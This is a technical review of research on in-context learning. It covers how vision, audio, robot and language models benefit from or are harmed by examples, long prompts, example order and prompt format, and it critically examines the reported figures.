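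Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, measured how bad the decline can get in 11 open models with 0.5 billion to 11 billion weights. The models classified photographs, items of clothing and simple geometric shapes in three separate tasks. Each task had four classes, so guessing would score 25%. In one condition the examples were labelled with the ordinary class names, such as "cat", and in another with arbitrary words.

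These are results for the photographs, with 8 or 16 examples depending on the model:

| Model | Ordinary names, no examples | Ordinary names, with examples | Arbitrary words, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion weights | 94% | 44% | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11 billion | 84% | 24% | 16% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5 billion | 72% | 4% | 16% |
| SmolVLM, 2 billion | 80% | 73% | 31% |
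| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | 96% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 96% | 96% | 61% |

Eight of the 11 models became less accurate on the photographs even though the examples were correctly labelled. Rostami calls this in-context collapse. Avoiding it is a different ability from learning from the pairs. The 2-billion-weight SmolVLM kept most of its accuracy but learned almost nothing from arbitrary words, so it was apparently still relying on its earlier training.

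In the clearest cases of collapse, most of the drop in accuracy came with the first example. The smaller Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 94% with no examples to 43% with one, recovered to 61% with two, and was 38% with 64. One example can show only one of the four labels, and a model that always repeats that label will be right a quarter of the time. The model would score about 43% if it repeated the label for about three queries in four and answered the rest as well as before. This fits Rostami's view that the affected models tend to copy the most recent label.

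That model always answered with a valid label, so formatting didn't cause its errors. LLaVA-OneVision's 4% score is harder to interpret because by then most of its answers weren't valid labels.

The largest of the 11 models, Llama 3.2 Vision, still collapsed, so larger models were not always safer. Rostami attributes the differences between models to how developers trained them to follow prompts. That is plausible, but a proper test would vary this training while keeping the rest of the model the same.

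On the photographs, the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 88% to 12% after a handful of examples, then partly recovered. Surprisingly, when the labels were arbitrary words, it learned them well above chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two of Amazon's Nova models did not show the sharp drop.

The 12% figure comes from one run with only 24 to 40 queries. With 24, it would mean three correct answers, and random guessing would do that badly about one time in nine. The result is therefore not firm evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than guessing, although sampling error can't explain a fall from 88%. The model could still tell the photographs apart, since it learned the arbitrary labels. Something about combining familiar names with examples seems to have caused the errors, but the scores aren't enough to identify it.

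To locate the fault in the open models, Rostami trained small adapters (sets of additional weights) in different parts of the network. An adapter in the early and middle layers, and in the part that passes visual information to the language model, raised one model's accuracy on arbitrary labels from 39% to 91% with 16 examples. An adapter of similar size in the late layers did not have this effect. Although the first adapter was trained only on the shapes, it also raised the model's accuracy from chance to 71% on photographs and 60% on clothing.

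This suggests that the affected model failed to combine the pictures with their labels, rather than working out the answer and failing to express it. The paper is inconsistent about what the adapter was trained to output. Its equations use the query's arbitrary label, but its description of the experiment says the target was the true class name. The results suggest that the target was the arbitrary label, the only one of the two that would reward a model for using the examples.

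### Speech: the format but not the task

Audio-language models take recordings as well as text. In *When Demonstrations Fail*, Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested what six of these models could learn from examples that contained sound. The tasks were to transcribe speech, identify the speaker's emotion, identify their gender, and answer questions about a recording. The models also had to follow a format, such as writing in capitals or explaining their reasoning first.

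The researchers removed the written guidance in stages. At first, every prompt described both the task and the format. They then removed the description of the format, and finally the description of the task, leaving the model with only recordings and correctly formatted answers. They excluded the question-answering task from this last stage because a model can't answer a question it hasn't been given.

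The table gives the share of answers in the right format for the other three tasks, averaged over prompts with one to eight examples:

| Model | All described, no examples | All described, with examples | Format not described | Neither described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 53.4% | 97.8% | 89.6% | 96.6% |
| BLSP-Emo | 70.6% | 98.0% | 90.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 80.2% | 93.6% | 79.7% | 88.6% |
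| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 95.7% | 98.8% | 69.4% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 99.0% | 99.9% | 81.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 41.6% | 57.6% | 32.1% | 44.4% |

Most of the models could pick up a format from examples alone, though less reliably than when the prompt also described it. Models that followed written instructions well did not always do well with only examples. DeSTA2.5-Audio, for instance, was among the best with a full description but one of the worst without it.

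The examples did not make the models better at the tasks themselves. When the prompt described the task, accuracy stayed roughly level from one example to eight. Without a description, accuracy was generally lower, and more examples did not make up the difference. Examples that included their reasoning helped in the last stage, but perhaps only because the reasoning described the task in words.

To find out which parts of the examples the models used, Piao and colleagues shuffled the answers among the recordings for two of the models. This did not affect the format of the models' answers and made little difference to naming emotions, but it hurt one model at naming gender when there were many examples. The emotion task has only four possible answers and the gender task has two, and a model can read these off a shuffled list just as easily. The researchers also blocked attention to parts of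 the examples. Blocking the answers reduced accuracy on both tasks to nearly zero, while blocking the recordings usually did less harm.

Transcription was different, because both shuffling the answers and blocking the recordings made it clearly worse. This is the best evidence that the models connect sounds with answers, though the paper treats it as a minor exception. Only a transcript that matches its recording shows that the task is transcription and not, say, writing a reply. By Pan and colleagues' definition, shuffling does not affect a model that only recognises tasks, but here the model may need correct pairs to recognise the task.

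The experiment also gave examples little chance to improve accuracy. The models had already learned to transcribe speech, and a few strangers' voices labelled "angry" or "sad" would not obviously help them classify the next voice. An invented rule, such as arbitrary names for different sounds, would test task learning better. Examples may also help more when they share something specific with the query. Roll and colleagues (2025), cited by Piao and colleagues, found that in-context learning improved speech recognition by adapting to particular speakers and varieties of a language.

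### Teaching a robot from a demonstration

A robot's policy is the program that turns camera images and other sensor readings into movements. In one-shot imitation, the policy also receives a single demonstration of a task, such as a video or a recorded movement, and has to do that task with the objects in new positions. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, write such a policy as

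A ~ π_θ(A | h, C)

Here θ is the fixed weights, C is the demonstration, h is what the robot has observed and done so far, and A is its next series of movements.

A demonstration can show a robot what to do but can't give it the physical skill to do it. For example, a packing robot that can already grip every part may still need to be shown the packing order. As a simple first test of whether a robot has learned from its context, Huang and colleagues propose changing only what the demonstration specifies and checking whether the robot's behaviour changes to match.

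Robot policies usually have to be trained to learn from examples in the prompt. Language models pick up this ability from ordinary text, which contains many lists and repeated patterns. But a robot's training data may consist of separate recordings with no demonstration before them, so nothing in training teaches the policy to connect one recording with the next. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Skild AI's S1 and Generalist's GEN-1.5 among the systems that use a single demonstration by a person or a robot.

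Simply adding demonstrations to the input can seriously harm a robot policy's performance. In *ICI-VLA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this with VLA-0, a policy that writes its movements as numbers in text. They identify two reasons. A long demonstration may not match the few movements the robot needs next, and two scenes that look alike may call for different motions. In either case, the policy may continue the numbers in the demonstration instead of responding to what the cameras show.

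Their own system therefore cuts about 11,200 recordings into about 140,000 short steps and retrieves the three most relevant ones for each situation. They trained the retrieval model to prefer steps with similar motions, measured by dynamic time warping, a distance that ignores differences in speed. For example, the paths 0, 1, 2 and 0, 0, 1, 2 have a distance of zero because the second only pauses at the start. They also hid some of the numbers in the correct answer while training the policy, so that it couldn't rely on continuing an exact sequence.

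| System | LIBERO | RoboTwin 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-0, no demonstrations | 94.5% | 34.6% |
| VLA-0, same retrieved steps but no hidden numbers | 71.5% | 10.7% |
| ICI-VLA | 97.7% | 60.4% |

The figures are success rates on two simulated benchmarks. On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, ICI-VLA succeeded 83.2% of the time. The second row is good evidence that useful demonstrations are not enough if the policy has not learned to use them.

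This is weaker evidence that the system can learn new tasks, because the library of steps came from the same two benchmarks and real robot used in the tests. Yang and colleagues kept the test recordings out of the library, but it could still contain the same tasks and objects. The retrieved steps may therefore work more like reminders of familiar tasks.

### Language models that control robots

Zhang and colleagues tested in-context imitation in a general language model without special training by letting GPT-6 Astra control a simulated robot directly. At each turn, the model received three camera images and the positions of the robot's arms, then chose where the hands should go next. Ordinary software with no learned parts converted these choices into joint movements.

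With no demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 trials across 42 tasks. The best of the 40 specialised policies on the benchmark's public leaderboard averaged 19.3%, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of trials with the same controls. GPT-6 Astra did much better on tasks that required understanding than on those that required precision. It succeeded in 60% of trials at arranging blocks into the largest possible number, but never succeeded at inserting tubes into a rack, which the best specialised policy did in 59% of trials.

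The researchers then gave it one demonstration of the same task with the objects in a different layout. They tested 340 pairs of task and layout from 34 tasks and compared each with a run that had no demonstration. The demonstration consisted of either images and hand positions or a text description of the same movement. Overall, the success rate fell when a demonstration was included.

One likely reason is that GPT-6 Astra could already determine what to do in many of these tasks. The benchmark prompt described the task and its scoring stages, and in a tile game the model picked the right tile but never completed the task. A demonstration can't easily fix an error in lifting height or timing. It could also mislead the model, because its hand positions come from a different layout. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations, so the result does not show that language models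 can't learn movements in context.

A demonstration was more useful when a language model did the planning and left delicate movements to a trained policy. In *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra this role, with one demonstration video for each basic task. They split each video when the gripper closed or opened, or when a door or drawer moved. The model read an outline before it started and could ask for a short clip of any step. They also told it to find the objects with its own cameras rather than take their positions from the video. Neither the language model nor the policy was trained further.

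On LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks with altered goals or object positions, this raised the success rate from 92.6% to 96.5%. How the video reached the model made a large difference on the longest tasks:

| What the model received | Altered goals | Altered positions |
|---|---|---|
| Written notes from earlier attempts | 85% | 72% |
| Notes and still images from the video | 86% | 74% |
| Notes and the whole video | 84% | 66% |
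| Notes, an outline and clips on request | 90% | 84% |

Each score in the last row comes from 50 attempts, so one attempt changes it by two points. The small differences between the first three rows could easily be due to chance. The overall improvement on LIBERO-PRO is better supported because it comes from 400 attempts with the video and 800 without.

Bao and colleagues also examined a sample of 100 of the model's requests for clips and found that 68 followed a mistake, such as a grip that failed to close. In one attempt, the robot closed its gripper on top of a coffee pot. The model then received the clip of that step, in which the demonstrator took the pot by its handle, and the robot did the same.

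In failed attempts, the model usually watched far more clips, 21 on average compared with four in successful attempts. It kept returning to the same grasp or door, but rewatching the clip did not make the policy that moved the hand any better at it.

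## How performance changes with more examples and longer context

Extra examples helped the video models on some tasks and made them worse on others. A learning curve plots a model's average score on new queries against the number of examples in its prompt. The curve can rise steadily, level off, or peak and then fall. In the regression tests, GPT-4 kept improving up to 500 examples, while GPT-4o-mini did no better with 500 than with 20.

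In theory, performance should not start to fall after many examples. An ideal Bayesian predictor with an accurate prior does no worse on average with more evidence, because it can give uninformative examples no weight. An inaccurate prior can cause an early dip, as Lin and Lee showed, but enough examples will overcome it. A fall after hundreds of examples therefore needs another explanation, possibly the length of the prompt.

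### Separating evidence from length

Adding examples gives the model more evidence but also a longer input. Let a(k, L) be a model's accuracy with k examples in a prompt of L tokens. If extra examples raise these numbers to k′ and L′, the change in accuracy splits into two parts:

a(k′, L′) − a(k, L) = [a(k′, L′) − a(k, L′)] + [a(k, L′) − a(k, L)]

Adding examples to a prompt gives the model more evidence but also makes the prompt longer. An experimenter can separate these effects by padding the shorter prompt with filler until it is as long as the one with more examples. Comparing the shorter prompt with and without padding measures the effect of length alone, and comparing the two prompts of equal length measures the effect of more evidence.

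Suppose a model scores 60% with 10 examples, 52% with the same 10 examples plus filler, and 75% with 1,000 examples. The extra length lowered accuracy by 8 points and the extra evidence raised it by 23, for a net gain of 15. If the evidence had added only 5 points, accuracy would have fallen by 3 even though the examples were informative. Both estimates also depend on the filler, since some text is more distracting.

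### From ten examples to thousands

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 far more examples than GPT-3's context window could hold. The model performed better than with few-shot prompts on both classification and text generation.

In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2025) studied the same effect in open models with 7 billion weights, using five classification datasets with 6 to 150 labels. In one of them, Banking-77, the model must identify which of 77 kinds of request a bank customer is making. For a version of Llama 2 with its context window extended to 80,000 tokens, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised accuracy by 36.8 points on average, and by 50.8 points on one dataset. Accuracy was still rising past 2,000 examples.

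Much of this gain probably comes from showing the model more of the labels. If 150 labels are equally common, ten random examples include about 6% of them, 100 include about half, and 1,000 include nearly all. The researchers allowed only valid labels as answers, so the model could still guess an unseen label from its name, but it had no example of how that label was used in the dataset.

Another test used two much stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, on the dataset with 150 labels, this time without restricting the answers. Accuracy levelled off early, while the share of invalid labels kept falling as the number of examples grew to 3,000. So some of the improvement came from learning which labels were valid.

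The choice of tasks also makes accuracy more likely to rise with more examples. Bertsch and colleagues left out tasks on which other researchers had found that long prompts did not reliably help. On some of the omitted tasks, accuracy was near zero at every prompt length or fell as the number of examples rose from one to ten.

### Choosing a few relevant examples

A model may not need thousands of examples if software picks the right ones for each query. Bertsch and colleagues used BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rarer words more weight. The table shows the best accuracy that two versions of Llama 2 reached with random and with retrieved examples:

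| Dataset | Labels | Random, 4K window | Random, 80K window | Retrieved, 4K window | Retrieved, 80K window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 82.3% | 90.0% | 90.8% | 94.3% |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4% | 77.2% | 78.8% | 83.9% |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 89.6% |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4% | 88.1% | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Clinic-150 | 150 | 60.9% | 89.3% | 87.6% | 93.8% |

The short-window version with retrieved examples scored higher than the long-window version with random examples on four of the five datasets. Each test had only 250 queries, so the smallest gaps could be due to chance, but the gap on Banking-77 was five points.

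Retrieval helps less as the prompt grows. On Banking-77, its lead over random selection shrank from 51.5 points with one example to 4.9 with 1,500, presumably because a random set that large already contains most of what a search would find. A fixed set of examples also saves computation because software can process it once and reuse the result, whereas retrieval produces a different prompt for every query.

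### More to look up

A thousand examples could help in two ways. The model might compare them with one another to find the boundaries between categories, or it might simply have more examples to search for ones that resemble the query.

Bertsch and colleagues divided the examples into blocks and let each example attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt. The query could still attend to everything. On Banking-77, blocks of 50 examples were enough to reach 95% of the accuracy of full attention. With the block size fixed at ten or more, adding more blocks greatly raised accuracy. The gain therefore seems to come mainly from having more examples to look up, much like the soft nearest-neighbour retrieval in TabPFN-3.

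Some mixing between examples is necessary, since accuracy fell to almost zero with blocks of fewer than ten examples. With blocks of 50, an example can still attend directly to up to 199 others, and information can travel further from block to block through successive layers. The result shows that the model doesn't need direct long-range attention between examples, but it may need other kinds of joint encoding.

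The order of the examples also mattered less in long prompts. Shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as shuffling 10. However, grouping examples by label lowered accuracy on Clinic-150 by 25.7 points with 1,169 examples. This fits the block experiment, because with about eight examples per label, most of an example's near neighbours would have the same label, and the model could not use local attention to contrast it with other categories.

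### A curve that turns down

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, used solved maths problems as examples and found a very different curve. As the number of examples grew, four models with up to 8 billion weights improved at first and then got worse. The researchers then tested two Qwen2.5 models, built for contexts of a million tokens, with up to 1,300 examples. Accuracy dropped sharply past 900 examples, though the 14-billion-weight model held up better than the 7-billion-weight one.

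Their conclusion that language models are few-shot learners but not many-shot learners is too broad for a test on one kind of task, and the results of Bertsch and colleagues contradict it for classification. In classification, a new labelled request may show the model a category it has not yet seen, whereas the solution to one maths problem rarely helps with the next. Once the first few solutions have shown the expected format, further ones lengthen the prompt but probably add little evidence.

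This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment increased the number of examples and the prompt length together. Hu and colleagues suggest that too many examples may exceed the model's attention capacity or interfere with generalisation. Repeating the test with a few solutions and enough filler to match the longer prompts would show how much of the decline comes from length.

### Length without new information

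Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) ran that kind of control on other tasks in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into the question and the information needed to answer it, and put filler between the two. Separately, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word, to check that it could still find all of it.

A model can retrieve information from a long prompt and still have trouble using it. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy at answering them was 24.2% lower than with short prompts. The filler in these prompts consisted of essays, which might have distracted the model, but accuracy also fell when the filler was blank spaces.

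In the most controlled version, they blocked all attention to the filler. The model could then attend to exactly the same text as in the short prompt, except that the question came 30,000 positions later. These are the resulting accuracies:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no gap | Llama, 30,000-token gap | Mistral 7B, no gap | Mistral, 30,000-token gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
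| School maths problems | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Writing short programs | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Distance must cause this drop, because nothing else changed. Attention depends partly on how far apart two tokens are, and training may rarely have required models to connect text that far apart.

Another test removed the gap by putting the blank spaces before the whole problem. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. The model could attend to the spaces in this test, so they may have diluted its attention to the problem. Softmax gives every token some weight, and many small weights add up. If a relevant token scores 8 higher than each filler token, it gets 97% of the attention among 100 filler tokens but only 9% among 30,000. The effect attributed to "length alone" may therefore have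 at least two separate causes.

The commercial models of the time were much less affected by longer input. With 30,000 blank spaces between the information and the question, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the maths problems and 1 on the multiple-choice questions, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the maths problems and lost 3.9 on the multiple-choice questions. Both still added the numbers perfectly. Severe losses from longer input therefore depend on the model and aren't inherent to transformers.

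Du and colleagues also found a simple remedy. They had Mistral recite the relevant text and then solve the problem in a fresh, short prompt. This raised accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7% on maths problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler. The method works only if the model can find the relevant text.

### Learning patterns from long contexts

Filler tests measure the cost of length but not whether a model can use a long run of real evidence. Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, built a benchmark for this and tested 30 models. They distinguish three abilities:

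- Recall means finding a fact that is in the context.
- State tracking means working out the result of a series of changes, such as where a ball is after someone has repeatedly swapped the cups.
- Pattern learning means inferring a distribution p(y | x) from many observations and using it to predict y for a new x.

Pattern learning is the closest of these to in-context learning in this report's sense. In one of its six tasks, the model reads a record of rock-paper-scissors games between two simulated players, each with a hidden strategy, and estimates the probabilities of their next moves. In another, the model reads a chess player's past games and predicts that player's move in a position that doesn't appear in those games. Each test has its own rule, so a model can't rely on knowing the dataset.

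The table gives z-scores, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for all models and lengths:

| Model | State tracking, 8K tokens | State tracking, 128K | Pattern learning, 8K | Pattern learning, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 | 1.09 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.92 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.71 |
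| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 1.17 |
| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | −0.46 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, with reasoning | 0.97 | −0.93 | −0.44 | −1.26 |
| Simple guessing strategies | −0.16 | −0.40 | 0.13 | −0.04 |

Yen and colleagues emphasise that state tracking and pattern learning both decline with length across the 30 models. The five commercial models' average state-tracking score fell from 2.01 to 0.94, much more than that of the guessing strategies. But their average pattern-learning score fell by 0.17, exactly as much as that of the guessing strategies, apparently because the longer tests were a little harder (in one task, for example, longer prompts contain more items to rank).

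A flat curve is still disappointing, because a prompt sixteen times as long contains far more observations to learn from. However, some of the tasks may contain little that can be learned. In two of them, the model has to classify market movements into five categories. Guessing scores about 20% on these tasks, and the average across all models and lengths was only 23%.

Models also failed in ways that had little to do with the amount of evidence. In one market task, the answer in two examples matched the last number in the input. The open model GPT-OSS-120B used this as its rule, ignored the remaining examples and got the answer wrong. Several reasoning models did worse than their base versions, often because they reached their token limit before answering.

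### Classification can survive when retrieval fails

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. For each ability, they averaged the scores s at successive lengths ℓ, weighting each interval by its width:

average = Σi (ℓi+1 − ℓi)(si + si+1)/2 ÷ (ℓn − ℓ0)

Each length is double the one before, so the interval from 512,000 to a million tokens supplies about half of the full-range average.

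Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 98.3 on in-context learning over this full range. On retrieval, it averaged 85.0 for lengths up to 128,000 tokens but 49.7 over the full range, which implies an average of about 45 beyond 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 similarly averaged 98.0 on in-context learning and 47.3 on retrieval over the full range.

LEAPS and ATLAS use the same terms for different tests, which helps explain why this result seems to conflict with LEAPS, where recall stayed nearly perfect and learning did not improve. Yen and colleagues tested recall with simple searches for planted facts, whereas the retrieval test in ATLAS requires a model to resolve references among eight related items scattered through the text. Yen and colleagues also ran a four-item version of the harder test, on which Gemma 4 31B's score fell from 91.1 to 62.8 as the context grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Its score on simple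 recall fell only from 100 to 99.1 over the same range.

The meaning of "in-context learning" differs too. In ATLAS it means classification from labelled examples, as in the experiments by Bertsch and colleagues. Such prompts are highly redundant, because any of several similar examples can supply the label. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of overlooking each relevant item, independently of the others. It will miss a single planted fact half the time, but will miss all ten useful examples in a prompt only about once in a thousand prompts. Pattern learning in LEAPS benefits less from this redundancy. One past game is weak evidence of a player's strategy, so the model has to combine many observations to estimate it.

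Redundancy among examples also helps models whose context windows are too short for the test. When a prompt doesn't fit, Huang and colleagues remove its middle, which may delete the only copy of a fact but leaves plenty of labelled examples. This may partly explain why GLM-5, an open model, lost 80.6% of its question-answering score when the tested range extended to a million tokens, while its in-context learning score did not fall.

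Only some models classify almost perfectly at these lengths. Over the full range of lengths, the 26 models' scores varied more on the in-context learning test than on any other ability measured by length.

### New rules and knowledge

Models can also learn from material other than labelled examples. Hu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models either a written description of a two-player game's rules and strategy or records of up to three earlier matches. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, did worse with the description in all six games. Match records also generally hurt it, cutting its win rate at checkers from 30% to 11%. The models with 14 billion and 32 billion weights usually improved with either type of material.

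The largest model's win rate rose from 60% to 80% at the board game Stratego and from 60% to 90% at a game of deception when its prompt included earlier games. Each rate comes from 20 matches, so the Stratego gain could easily be chance. The overall pattern across model sizes is better supported, and it agrees with earlier evidence that learning a new task from the prompt needs a larger model than recognising a familiar one.

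*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder test, with 1,899 tasks that depend on new knowledge or rules supplied in the context. An answer gets credit only if it meets all of a task's requirements. In the February 2026 results, models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

Models can get scores this low even if they learned a lot from the context. If a task has 15 requirements and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will solve the task only 21% of the time. The results also predate the GPT-5.6 models in LEAPS, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

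The scores for each kind of task are more informative than the overall score. On tasks that required inducing a law from data, the average was only 11.8%. The model had to find the rule itself instead of being given it, and then apply it without a mistake because scoring was all-or-nothing.

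## Why the same examples can help or harm

A few-shot score depends on which examples are chosen, their order and their formatting, as well as how many there are. A reliable model's accuracy should stay about the same after changes that don't affect the task, such as swapping two examples or replacing a colon with a dash.

Suppose two models both score 80% without examples. Given the same four examples in four different orders, they score as follows:

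| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 65% | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Model B | 71% | 70% | 69% | 70% | 70% |

Model A has high variance, but the examples don't lower its average score. They lower Model B's score by ten points, although its results are stable. The table doesn't show whether either model predicts one label too often. If half of the reviews are positive and a model labels 80% of all the reviews positive, it has a systematic bias. Bias can also make a model unstable, because a model that favours the label of the last example will give different answers when a different label comes last.

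### Order and format in early models

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) prompted GPT-2 and GPT-3 with the same four labelled film reviews in all 24 possible orders. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is no better than guessing. An order that gave 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 gave 51.6% with the next size down. The rankings of the 24 orders for two sizes of GPT-3 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

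With most of the bad orders, the model gave far too many reviews the same label. Lu and colleagues used this pattern to pick better orders without extra labelled data. They had the model write new reviews, classified these using each order, and kept the orders whose predicted labels were most evenly spread. This raised the largest GPT-2's accuracy on film reviews from 66.8% to 81.8%. The method suits benchmarks with balanced classes, but it could pick the wrong orders if 95% of the real cases belonged to one class.

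In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the examples and their order fixed and changed only the layout. They varied the punctuation after headings such as "Passage", the spacing, the capitalization and the numbering of options. For each of 53 tasks, they tried ten random formats and measured the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, was 76. Using larger models, more examples or instruction tuning did not eliminate these gaps.

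Format can also change which model looks better. When one of two Llama 2 models, with 13 billion and 70 billion weights, beat the other by at least two points in one format, another format had a 14% chance of reversing the result by at least as much.

### Frequent labels, recent labels and calibration

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, traced much of GPT-3's instability to a bias towards labels that were common in the prompt, labels near its end, and words common in pretraining text. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, so the last label outweighed the most frequent one. Some vision-language models whose performance collapses when they are given examples also seem to copy the latest label.

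This helps explain why one example can be worse than none. On a task with 14 topics, GPT-3's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues found that such drops occurred because the model kept repeating the only label in the prompt.

Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the bias with an input that has no content. In one prompt, they gave GPT-3 a negative review, a positive review and then "N/A" in place of a new review. An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%, which leaves 38.2% for "Negative". The correction divides each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A":

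score(label) = p(label | examples, x) / p(label | examples, "N/A")

Suppose the model gives a new review 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative". Without calibration, the answer is "Positive". The corrected scores are

- Positive: 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94
- Negative: 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10

Dividing each score by the sum of the two gives 46% for "Positive" and 54% for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative". With two labels, calibration is equivalent to raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

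Because "N/A" might hint slightly at one label, Zhao and colleagues averaged the results for three contentless inputs. Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points and made it more stable. But calibration only moves the cut-off, and no cut-off classifies both reviews correctly if a good one gets 55% for "Positive" and a bad one gets 60%. Lu and colleagues found that large differences between example orders remained after calibration.

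### Order in newer models

These figures all come from older models such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and Llama 2. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models with up to 27 billion weights, along with GPT-5 nano. For each task, it used ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. Changing the order produced an average standard deviation of 2.0 points in accuracy, and changing the examples produced 2.3. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples.

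The 7.5 points that Sclar and colleagues reported for formats is the gap between the best and worst of ten, so it isn't directly comparable to the standard deviation of two points here. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of ten differ by about three standard deviations, or about six points in this case.

A user can look for a good order by testing many orders of the examples on labelled queries, and Li and colleagues found that about 250 queries were enough. However, the best order for one set of maths problems did no better than average on another. A user with 250 labelled cases could also put them all in the prompt, and order tends to matter less with that many examples, at least for classification.

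Reordering the examples can have very little effect on full-size commercial models when a question has a single right answer. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), it changed at most 0.5% of Gemini Pro and Flash's answers to school maths problems. It changed 32% to 54% of the programs they wrote, but two different programs can both be correct, so these changes don't measure lost accuracy.

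The order of examples may affect accuracy more when the examples contain worked solutions rather than labels. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) compared five random orders of the same examples. On classification tasks, accuracy varied little between orders in long prompts, as Bertsch and colleagues had also found. On reasoning tasks, where the examples contained worked solutions, accuracy varied more between orders as the number of examples grew.

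Order can still have large effects when a model processes many inputs together instead of learning from examples. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) found gaps of at least 40 points between the best and worst arrangements in every model tested. These arrangements placed inputs with particular labels at chosen positions, which is a harsher test than random shuffling.

### Format in newer models

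How much format matters now seems to depend heavily on the model. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the layout of long lists of instructions, in prompts without examples. With 40 or 80 instructions, most models' scores changed by no more than about 2.5 points, but Gemini Flash's score dropped by 18.1 points in one comparison. This happened because many of its replies contained a fragment of what looked like hidden checking of the rules instead of the essay, not because the scoring was strict.

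The best format depends on the model. In *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026), a small test on electrical networks, the same format gave Gemini 2.5 Pro its lowest average error and Claude Sonnet 4.5 its highest.

A standard few-shot prompt can badly understate a model's ability. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five legal classification tasks with such a prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored over 87% on all of them. On one task, a simpler prompt without examples raised GPT-5.4's accuracy to 92.9%. The simpler prompt also changed the format, so this doesn't prove that the examples caused the low score.

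### When the scoring method is at fault

Some measured sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how researchers score answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 differently worded templates. On multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

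The first figure came from log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities of the permitted answers, such as the letters A to D. If the model's most likely reply begins "The answer is", all four letters may have tiny probabilities, and the largest is weak evidence of the answer the model would have written. Strict matching can cause similar errors by rejecting correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. Strict matching gave results about as stable as the judge's on maths problems, where the scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions.

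*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) supports this with 140,000 answers from four models. Much of the difference in accuracy between formats came from how often a program could extract an answer.

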